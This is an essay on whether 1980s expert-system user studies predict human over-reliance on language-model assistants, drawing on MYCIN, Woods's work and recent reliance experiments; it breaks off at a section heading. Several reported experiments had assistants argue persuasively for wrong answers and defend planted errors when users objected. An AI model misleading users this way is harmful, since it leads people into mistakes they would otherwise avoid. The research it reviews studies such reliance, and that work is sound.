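# Whether expert-system user studies predict human reliance on language-model assistants

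## What is being compared, and what would count as prediction?

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied how technicians, pilots, dispatchers and laboratory staff worked with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules about one narrow subject to produce a diagnosis, plan or recommendation. They reported that users became passive, that users followed the program into its mistakes, and that people did better when the program commented on their work than when it gave them an answer. Today, people who want advice from a machine usually turn to a language-model assistant, a conversational program that runs on a large language model and answers questions or does tasks across many subjects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025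 and that about 30% of their messages concerned paid work. Whether the older studies predict how people behave with these assistants depends on how similar the two kinds of program are and on what counts as prediction.

### How an expert system worked

A well-documented example is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, collected a decade of experiments with MYCIN and related systems. Their opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, mostly in the form "if A and B are true, conclude C". The inference engine is the general procedure that applies those rules to a case. This separation let engineers add or correct a rule without rewriting the rest of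 the program.

In forward chaining, an inference engine starts from the known data and draws whatever conclusions the rules allow. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, in which the engine starts from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, finds the rules that could achieve it, and treats each condition of those rules as a new goal. When no rule can settle a condition, the engine prompts the user for the answer.

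An invented case shows what this was like to use. A technician faces a water pump that delivers nothing, and has a program with three rules:

1. If the motor is not turning and the relay (an electrically operated switch) is not passing current, replace the relay.
2. If there is voltage at the relay's input and none at its output, the relay is not passing current.
3. If the motor is turning and the outlet pressure is zero, replace the impeller, the rotating part that moves the water.

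The goal is to name a part to replace. The engine takes rule 1 and works back to its first condition. No rule can establish whether the motor is turning, so the program displays the question, and the technician types "no". Rule 2 can establish the second condition, so the next question is about voltage at the relay's input. The technician does not see the point of this question and types "why". The program prints rule 2 and a line explaining that the answer will help determine whether the relay is passing current. The technician takes the readings and types "yes" for the input and "no" for the output. The program recommends replacing the relay. If the technician now types "how", the program lists rules 1 and 2 and the three answers that satisfied them.

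Suppose, though, that the supply tank is empty and a float switch has turned the relay off to protect the pump. The relay works, so replacing it will not start the pump. The advice is wrong even though every answer the technician gave was true and the engine applied every rule correctly. The technician may have noticed the empty tank on the way in, but none of the questions concerns the tank, and there is nowhere to type the observation. The printed explanation accurately records how the program reached its advice, but it does not mention float switches.

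MYCIN had the same traits on a larger scale. It usually asked the doctor 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor could not volunteer a fact before the program asked for it, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford book. Its diagnoses came from a list of 120 organisms. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "why" and "how" commands, which worked much as in the pump example. A second "why" brought up the next goal in the chain, and a "how" about something the doctor had typed earlier got the reply "You said so". Neither command could explain the medical reasons behind a rule. The program also did not reliably catch nonsense. The computer scientist John McCarthy tried to fool it by entering a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. The team had meant to try the program on hospital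 wards but never did, so MYCIN shows how such programs worked but provides little evidence of how doctors would have used one day to day.

Expert systems were narrow by design. At the height of enthusiasm for them, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) wrote in *Expert Systems* that these programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus. Their main example of success was R1, later called XCON, which checked and completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. It grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500 and came to handle over 97% of the orders for one line of machines. Bobrow and his colleagues also observed that the rules in such systems often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain, which is the flaw the pump technician ran into.

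Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, looks back on the period from the present boom. Investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985, and specialist companies sold tools for building them, but by the end of the decade the field was entering an "AI winter" of scarce funding. Senator lists the limits that researchers had by then come to accept. The programs were brittle, meaning their output became unreliable at or beyond the edge of their subject. They lacked common sense, could not learn, coped badly with incomplete or uncertain information, and cost a great deal to build and maintain. Many also addressed only a small part of a professional's work, such as diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's day.

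Senator compares this history with the boom in language models and asks whether the new boom might end in disillusionment, a sober settling-down, or a transformation like the one the internet brought about. The comparison covers technologies, investment and research trends, including counts of conference papers with "expert system" or "large language model" in the title, but it does not cover users. Studies of how people use a technology can remain sound even if the technology fails commercially. Users can also repeat old mistakes with a new technology that has none of the limits Senator lists.

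### How a language-model assistant differs

Senator describes a language model as another method of capturing knowledge. Engineers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, often after long interviews with specialists. A language model instead acquires its knowledge from the mass of uncurated text on the internet. That knowledge is extensive and easy to access but may be inaccurate, and it is stored in a very large number of numerical weights that people can hardly inspect.

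Almost everything about the pump technician's session changes with a language-model assistant. The technician opens the conversation, describes the fault in ordinary words, and can mention the empty tank in the first sentence. The assistant may well identify the float switch at once. It may also list several causes without recommending any, or recommend one confidently. If the technician asks why, it generates an explanation that can be clearer than any printout of rules and can draw on the physics of pumps, but is not a record of the computation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that such explanations can be unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that models state fabrications in the same fluent, confident language as facts.

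| | Expert system | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One narrow task, often with a fixed list of possible answers | Many subjects, with no fixed list of answers |
| Source of knowledge | Rules that engineers and specialists wrote and that people can read | Text from the internet, absorbed into weights that people can hardly inspect |
| Control of the dialogue | The program sets the questions and their order | The user opens, adds facts and changes direction |
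| Explanation | A list of the rules used | Newly generated text, which may not match how the answer arose |
| Typical failure | Wrong or useless output on cases the rules do not cover | Plausible, fluent errors that are hard to anticipate, even on familiar subjects |

The left-hand column describes the standard consultation program, but some programs worked differently. In an experimental version of ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program for cancer treatment, the doctor proposed a plan first and the program flagged it only if it looked clearly inferior.

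The two machines differ greatly on every row, and a reader could reasonably conclude that studies of the first are irrelevant to the second. The main reason to doubt this is the argument that a person and a machine form one unit, a joint cognitive system, whose performance depends on how the two divide the work. On that view, the technician's position matters more than the pump program's rules. Finding out whether people given a language model end up in the same position requires measuring what they do.

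### Reliance as two rates

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's advice, and two rates describe it. The first is the share of right advice that users accept, and its shortfall from 100% is under-reliance. The second is the share of wrong advice that users accept, which is over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use the same definitions and call reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Doing this is called filtering here, and the gap between the two rates shows how well people do it.

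An overall acceptance rate does not show how well users tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a machine gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right. One user accepts 70% of the right advice (56 pieces) and 70% of the wrong (14). Another accepts 85% of the right advice (68) and 10% of the wrong (2). Both follow the machine 70 times out of 100, but only the second filters out most of the wrong advice. An old study that reports only how often operators followed a program therefore doesn't answer the most important question, which is whether they accepted right advice more often than wrong.

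Agreeing with the machine is not reliance if the person would have reached the same answer unaided. Many experimenters therefore record the person's answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter in this design. A person who starts out wrong and receives right advice can switch to the right answer or keep the wrong one. A person who starts out right and receives wrong advice can keep the right answer or switch to the wrong one.

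Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated both rates in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. When the machine disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and accepted the wrong advice in 20%. Under-reliance was a much larger problem than over-reliance. On these figures, people ended up right in roughly 52% of the disagreements, and would have been right in roughly 62% if they had always adopted the machine's answer.

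The advice in the datasets of Berger and colleagues was a label or a probability, whereas Jones and colleagues studied conversation. They had a language model argue for an assigned answer to short questions about science, logic and probability. The answer was always right for some groups and always wrong for others. In one experiment, among people who never learned the correct answers, the model persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. People therefore accepted far more advice of both kinds than in the data of Berger and colleagues, and over-reliance was more than twice as high. Conversation may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks differ too much and Jones and colleagues deliberately picked questions that people find hard and are unsure about. But the comparison does show that people can rely on machines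 too much in one setting and too little in another, and that telling which requires knowing how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

Trust questionnaires measure neither rate. They measure an attitude, normally with one score for the whole system, so they cannot show whether a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Trust scores are also a poor guide to how often people follow advice at all. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated with following the advice at r = .425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI systems' accuracy but relied on them anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

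Jones and colleagues found the same split between ratings and behavior in an experiment. After four conversations without feedback, each participant discussed a question they had confidently answered correctly, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Participants whose assistant had always been wrong gave in 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those whose assistant had always been right, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, the two groups rated their assistants differently for deceptiveness.

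The two rates require advice that is clearly right or wrong and a clear moment of acceptance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a long exchange about a draft or a personal decision often has neither, because the user may keep one sentence and drop another, or adopt the assistant's framing of the problem without following its recommendation. In such exchanges, the rates measure reliance only partially at best.

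### Four things an old study might predict

Suppose a 1990 experiment found that technicians with the pump program replaced a healthy relay in 40% of trials, and technicians without it in 15%. That result could hold for language-model assistants in four senses, and each old finding is judged on all four in the sections that follow.

The least demanding standard is the direction of the effect. If people with a language model also make this kind of mistake more often than people without one, the old study predicted the direction correctly. That is not very impressive when the result is easy to guess, such as that wrong advice misleads some people. It would be more impressive if a surprising old finding also held for language models, for instance that explanations failed to help users spot errors.

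Predicting the size of an effect is a much harder test. Jones and colleagues' assistants persuaded people 84% of the time in their first two experiments and 42% of the time in the conversations of the third, largely because participants in the third were confident and correct about the last question. If changing the questions can halve the figure within one research programme, a percentage from 1990 can't be expected to carry over to a different machine, task and population. A rough ordering might still carry over, such as which of two designs leads to more over-reliance.

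An effect can also recur for a new reason, in which case the old study predicted the outcome but not the mechanism. The pump technician made the error because the program's sequence of questions determined what was relevant and left no way to mention the empty tank. Someone using a language model can mention the tank and still make the same error, because a well-written argument persuades them to replace the relay.

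The cause matters because the remedy depends on it. Letting users volunteer facts would have helped the pump technician, but it doesn't help people whose assistant already accepts any facts they type. A remedy also has to be judged on both rates. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and a machine judge a case separately and a second person, who has not seen the machine's answer, settles any disagreement. It was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It would have looked like a failure if judged only on over-reliance, because the second person rejected the machine's wrong answers in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% when people received advice in the usual way.

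Some remedies depend more on the setting than on the machine. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. A technician who fits a new relay gets that kind of feedback within minutes, by seeing whether the pump starts, but someone who asks an assistant whether to change careers may wait years for it.

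## Why expect findings about rule-based programs to hold for language models?

The best argument for applying the old findings to language models concerns how work is divided between person and machine, and has little to do with rules. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods criticised designs in which the machine solved the problem while the person collected data for it and rejected its bad answers. If that division of labour caused the trouble, replacing hand-written rules with a language model helps only where it also changes who does what.

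### The machine solves and the person filters

Woods, then at Westinghouse, analysed an imaginary but typical advice-giving program. The user opens a session, and the program requests data and offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution. The builders consider the program successful if its solutions are usually correct, and they leave the user to gather the data and carry out the decisions. The pump technician in the earlier example works this way, taking the readings the program requests and fitting the part it specifies.

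The machine controls the interaction because it sets the questions, and research on other computerised work had already linked machine control to poorer performance. Designers of medical programs tended to worry instead that doctors ignored good advice. Some suggested letting doctors enter the facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. Woods saw this kind of resistance to advice as a symptom of problems such as machine control, which entering unused facts does not fix.

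Some of the evidence comes from human advisers rather than programs. Alty and Coombs studied the staff who advised computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better meetings, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. If a human expert who takes over the conversation gets the same poor result as an expert system, hand-written rules cannot be the only cause of that result. However, harder problems might also lead advisers to take over, so the comparison does not prove that taking over caused the poor results.

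The user of the imaginary consultant is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine. In practice the user can only accept or reject its answer, often with no good way of telling which is right. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind and expected it to drive people to extremes. Some would reject everything, perhaps looking for signs that the machine was unreliable. Others would accept everything, because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious for them. For example, a technician whose employer logs every departure from the program's advice would be excused for fitting an unnecessary relay on that advice, but not for wrongly leaving the old one in against it. Referring a case to a human specialist normally avoids the bind, because the specialist takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

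The problem is worse when the user took no part in the work. Woods quoted an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits and sometimes stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and ends up rethinking the whole layout. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem among software developers who supervise coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own. The developers lose familiarity with the code they are supposed to review and struggle to fix even simple faults.

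A user who wants to catch bad answers can solve the problem independently and compare results. Woods doubted that this made good use of the user and the machine, because both do the same job instead of contributing different kinds of knowledge. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements. This redundancy beat ordinary advice, but the second person often made the machine's mistake independently, which suggests that people and machines tend to find the same cases hard.

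All these complaints rest on the standard that a person and machine together should do better than either could alone. A program that is right 90% of the time fails this standard if its users, with its help, are right 88% of the time. Woods expected the typical consultant program to fail it, and a later section examines whether people working with language models meet it.

*Cognitive Technologies* contains no experiment on people using an expert system. Its evidence came from a steel mill, cockpit automation, work at computer screens, simpler decision aids and human advisers. The essay therefore already predicted that findings about one kind of machine would hold for another, and the technician study in the next section was an early test of that prediction.

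### Filtering as signal detection

In a footnote, Woods proposed measuring filtering with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. Unlike a plain error count, the theory separately measures how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) and how readily the user accepts an answer of either kind (the criterion).

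Suppose a technician judges how sound each piece of advice seems on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores average 50 for wrong advice and 60 for right advice, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The two distributions overlap heavily, so some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so here d′ = (60 − 50) / 10 = 1. The criterion is the score above which the technician accepts the advice.

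Ana and Ben both have a sensitivity of 1. Ana accepts any advice that scores above 50, while Ben accepts only advice that scores above 60. Each receives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (accepts above 50) | 84%, or 67 of 80 | 50%, or 10 of 20 |
| Ben (accepts above 60) | 50%, or 40 of 80 | 16%, or 3 of 20 |

Ana's over-reliance is three times Ben's, although they are equally good at recognising a bad answer. Ben accepts seven fewer wrong answers than Ana but rejects 27 more right ones, so whether he does better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A training course that taught Ana to respond as Ben does would cut her over-reliance by two-thirds without improving her judgement. The double bind can likewise move the criterion to one extreme or the other without changing sensitivity.

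The example also shows a weakness in measuring filtering by the gap between the two acceptance rates, which can change even when sensitivity doesn't. The gap is 34 percentage points for both Ana and Ben. A third technician who accepts everything above 40 would take 98% of the right advice and 84% of the wrong. The gap would then be only 14 points, although sensitivity would still be 1.

Nobody can observe impressions directly, but the two acceptance rates are enough to estimate both quantities. If z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it, then

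d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

A negative c means that the user accepts readily, and a positive c means that the user is reluctant to accept. Ana's c is −0.5 and Ben's is +0.5.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed this signal-detection approach for people who check the output of AI systems, and Berger and colleagues applied it to advice. In Berger's data, people accepted an average of 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were both poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept any. For the persuasive language model that Jones and colleagues tested, the rates were 81% and 48%, which give a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about −0.4. The comparison is rough, because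 each of Jones's participants used an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. Still, it suggests that over-reliance was much higher in conversation because people were more willing to accept answers, not because they were worse at judging them.

Machines also have a criterion, which for an automatic alarm is the threshold at which it sounds. Designers usually set this threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm by itself. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) modelled the alarm and the operator who checks it as one detection system, of the kind found in cockpits and power-plant control rooms. It showed that the usual threshold is not the best one for the pair, because their combined performance also depends on the operator's workload and way of monitoring. An alarm that sounds often, for instance, leaves a busy operator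 less time to check each warning.

A language model has a comparable threshold for how confident it must be before it answers. When its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, raising the threshold also withholds many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. A designer who raises the threshold to protect users from errors therefore faces the same kind of trade-off as Ben.

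### The questions that were open in 1985

Woods wrote that very little was known about what helps people filter another decision-maker's solutions, and asked how well they do it, what expertise it takes and what cues they use. Most of these were open questions, but the rest of the essay leans towards an answer to several of them. Turned into predictions, they read roughly as follows:

1. People who see only an answer and a justification are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.
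2. Recognising a wrong answer, or a case beyond the machine's abilities, takes some expertise in the subject.
3. Justifying the answer at greater length does not by itself make people better at judging it.
4. People can catch some errors because an answer looks odd for that type of problem, or because they have learned where the machine usually fails.
5. People who rely on the machine lose, or never acquire, the expertise they need to check it.
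6. A machine that offers its own solution narrows the range of alternatives the user considers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the first prediction directly. In the study, 122 people saw answers from three language models, with the models' explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would put more confidence in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities would therefore have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the explanations didn't convey that information. The models are now old and most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so the 60% figure describes filtering under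 poor conditions.

Experts do better, as the second prediction implies. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of a set of language models that rate teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in it. Their figure comparable to the 60% above was 77%. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct output, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, close to Ana's, with an even more lenient criterion for accepting output. Noticing an error also had little effect on their own ratings, 21% of which they revised after seeing wrong output and 17% after seeing correct output.

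The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists with different levels of experience read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers lost much of their accuracy. The suggestion was a category without any argument, so the study cannot show whether fluent text would have misled the radiologists more.

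Expertise affects the benefits as well as the risks. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors and made no difference to those of specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the gains. The doctors who stood to benefit from the model were also less equipped to check its suggestions, because they knew less about the diseases.

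The evidence is less clear on whether wrong answers look suspicious. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), people answered 67% of questions correctly when the model was right and 25% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they spent less time on the question (63 seconds, compared with 71), asked fewer follow-up questions and reported slightly more confidence in their answers. If they had doubted the output, they should have taken longer. However, the averages may include some people who saw the error at once and confidently gave their own answer.

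### The case against transfer

Watching skilled people at work takes a long time, and the old studies were often small. If six of eight technicians follow a wrong instruction, an observer learns that competent people can do this, and may also learn why. But the observer learns little about how often they do it, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. Such findings can support predictions about an effect's direction or mechanism, but not its size.

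The old studies also dealt mostly with trained staff working in their own field, whereas people ask language models about subjects they know nothing about. If experts are better at spotting bad advice, the old studies probably underestimate how often today's lay users accept it. They may also overestimate how often lay users reject good advice, because a specialist often has a competing opinion to defend and a novice may have none.

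Each study looked at one narrow task and usually one program, so a finding might apply only to that task. Woods (1994) answered this objection in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, an address to cognitive scientists, arguing that some regularities hold across fields but that researchers can discover them only by learning the details of a particular field. By then Woods could point to similar surprises with automation in aviation and medicine. Woods's argument is a good reason to begin with a narrow study, but it does not show which findings are general. Cockpits and operating theatres are also far more like each other than like a home where someone asks a chatbot about a rash, because both have trained teams using specialised equipment. Woods stressed that practitioners keep adapting their tools and habits when a machine causes trouble, which a study of people's first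 few hours with a program can miss.

Finally, researchers often studied what happened when a machine they knew to be defective failed, and modern experimenters do this too. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's output, and in the mammogram study 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure what share of wrong advice people accept, but it does not show how much harm results, because that also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If the machine advising Ana and Ben were right 98 times in 100, Ana would accept one wrong answer and Ben fewer than one, but Ben would still reject 33 more right answers than Ana.

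Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argued that the more intelligent a machine is, the more it needs the skills of working with people, although those figures might suggest that a more capable machine needs less from its user. They pointed out that advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than their predecessors, and that investment in autonomous systems had raised the US Department of Defense's operating costs. Both examples involve equipment that specialists operate, whereas anyone can start using a language model by typing a sentence, so the argument does not directly carry over. A reason that fits language models better comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who note that the models' long, open-ended output often has no single correct answer to check it against. A more capable model's output may be harder to check even if it contains fewer mistakes.

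### How much of the 1985 arrangement survives in a chat session

The user of a language-model assistant is still responsible for judging its output. Anthropic's consumer terms tell users not to rely on any output without independently confirming its accuracy, and warn that detail can make a wrong answer look accurate. OpenAI's business terms make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and suitable. This is the filtering job that Woods described. Mitchell and colleagues, who write mainly about agents, say the means of doing it well are "virtually absent". They add that developers of agents still measure success largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. The machine is therefore still judged by itself, as it was with expert systems.

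The other half of the double bind is weaker. Someone using an assistant privately can ignore it without explaining why. An employee may have less freedom, for example if a manager's deadlines leave no time for checking. Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, the user can also question it, correct a fact, or keep one paragraph and discard the rest. Agents narrow these options again. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention to the requests.

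The 1985 argument starts from the machine controlling the questions, which it mostly doesn't do in open conversation. A later section covers the consequences. Woods also assumed that users know a good deal about the subject, and criticised designers for treating them as incompetent. That criticism applies to a doctor or an engineer who consults a language model about work, but not to someone with no medical training who asks about a blood test and may have nothing to contribute beyond their symptoms.

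The essay also described what a good adviser does, including answering questions about side effects, preconditions and what would happen if the user tried something else. A language-model assistant can discuss these things, which MYCIN could not, but whether it does depends largely on what the user asks. If a technician types "which part should I replace?", the assistant does the diagnosis, much as the program did in 1985. The technician keeps a share of the diagnosis by asking questions such as "what else could stop this pump?"

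## Do users become passive when the machine does the reasoning?

A technician who uses the pump program passively answers every question it asks and installs the part it names without forming a view of what is wrong with the pump. An active user keeps a diagnosis in mind, takes readings the program did not request, and becomes suspicious when a question or instruction doesn't fit the diagnosis.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, applied the argument of *Cognitive Technologies* to technicians working with an expert system. User studies of that period found that a machine that does the reasoning leads people to use it passively, and that passive users do worse when the machine goes wrong.

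The pump with the empty tank shows why the second claim is plausible. The program advises both a passive technician and an active one to replace a healthy relay. The passive technician replaces it, sees that the pump still doesn't work, and can only run the program again, which repeats the same questions and advice. The active technician wonders why the relay has switched off and remembers the tank.

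Watching technicians at work is not enough to settle either claim. Someone who knows the equipment well is more likely to form a view and to notice a bad instruction, so active users might do better even if being active didn't help them. Some people also follow a paper manual passively, so a program may not be the cause when its users are passive.

Another disagreement is whether the role or the person makes users passive. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) list among their premises that an erroneous action is a symptom, not a cause, and should start an investigation rather than end one. On that view, the technician who fits the relay is passive because the job consists of gathering data and following orders. The rival view is that some people avoid mental effort whatever the job. If the role matters most, changing the conditions of the work should change how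 the same sort of people behave.

### When people can ignore the machine

Users of an expert system had to answer its questions to get any advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead let people use an assistant as much or as little as they liked. Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

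A chat window running the language model GPT-4o appeared with each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 people who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

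These participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity of about 0.6 and a criterion of about −1.1. They were therefore much more willing to accept an answer than Ana, whose criterion was −0.5, and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure overstates reliance, however, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide, but it averages over all the puzzles where the assistant offered a wrong answer, and people consulted it on only about 53% of those. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as the unaided group, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, which means more than half of those who would have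 been right went wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but continues to reason about the problem. To separate the two, they looked at cases where people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They counted following the advice as surrender (73.2% of these cases) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong.

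This classification uses participants' answers to infer what they were thinking. It counts people who adopted a wrong answer as having surrendered, even if they worked through the justification and found it convincing, and it leaves out people who copied a right answer without reading the justification. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people adopt wrong answers they could have avoided, but weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking.

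The third experiment bears on whether passivity comes from the role or the person. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice (92.2% against 87.6%). Their sensitivity was about 1.2, compared with 0.3, while the criterion differed much less (−0.8 against −1.0). The extra pay and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a general warning to be careful might not have done.

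People behaved quite differently with the same assistant under different conditions, which supports the view that passivity depends on the situation. But those with money at stake and constant feedback still followed 58% of the wrong advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback, and the feedback let people discover that the assistant was often wrong.

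Lack of time does not seem to be the main reason people follow bad advice. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy, but people followed 72% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 75% without a time limit.

In that experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and they did about as well as people without an assistant. Across all three experiments, wrong advice harmed people more if they said they trusted AI, and less if they enjoyed effortful thinking or scored well on a short intelligence test.

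In the first experiment, people with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although the assistant was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the assistant gave them more wrong answers. People normally check an answer when they doubt it, so this extra confidence could help keep them passive.

### What passive use looks like

Puzzle answers show little about how people worked. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* is closer to the older practice of watching users. A browser extension recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people from two universities as they worked with GPT-4 on three tasks. They ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The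 researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to cluster similar stretches, and looked for clusters that came mainly from people whose final work contained either many or few of the planted errors.

People with high and low over-reliance differed in much the same way as the passive and active technicians. When planning the trip, those with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. When ranking the survival items, some people with high over-reliance went back to the assistant's answer for each item, whereas those with low over-reliance read the answer and then ranked the items themselves.

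Some participants with low over-reliance also read the task carefully before they consulted the assistant. One said "I had a rough outline in my mind", and another had tried to imagine being in Copenhagen. Reading carefully first never appeared in a group linked to high over-reliance. This pattern is the study's best evidence that forming a view before consulting the assistant is associated with catching errors.

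The evidence about pasting is weaker. Anyone who pastes a paragraph with a planted error keeps the error unless they edit it out, so part of the correlation between pasting and over-reliance comes from how the researchers measured over-reliance. They also gave every stretch of a recording the score for the whole task, so the data cannot show when a person went wrong. Only 18 of the 154 groups the software produced passed the researchers' checks and clearly indicated high or low over-reliance.

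The old account does not fit nine people in a high over-reliance group in the ranking task, who paused for a while and then typed questions to the assistant, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant described explaining why they disagreed and then being persuaded by the reply. People who do this are not passive, because they have a view of the problem and defend it, yet they still end up with the machine's mistakes. The researchers had instructed the model to defend its errors, which may have made this outcome more common than usual. When a doctor objected, MYCIN could only print its rules, whereas a language-model assistant can produce counterarguments, so being active may protect people less than it once did.

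*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used AI tools in their jobs at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%). They were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely to report it when they had more confidence in their own. Overall, they said thinking critically took less effort with the AI than without it.

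Participants mostly described critical thinking in this work as making sure that the output was good enough. Only 6 of the 319 described working out their goals before turning to the tool, and 30 described thinking as they wrote or revised a prompt. People may well have done both without mentioning it. But if the answers are at all representative, much of the thinking left to users is filtering the output, which Woods worried about in 1985.

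The survey can't show that AI made anyone think less. People judged their own thinking from memory, after reading examples of critical thinking. Nobody knows how often they would have reported thinking critically on the same tasks without AI. Their confidence in the AI may also be justified. Someone who lets a model shorten a routine email without much thought has probably judged the risk correctly.

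### From passive use to lost skill

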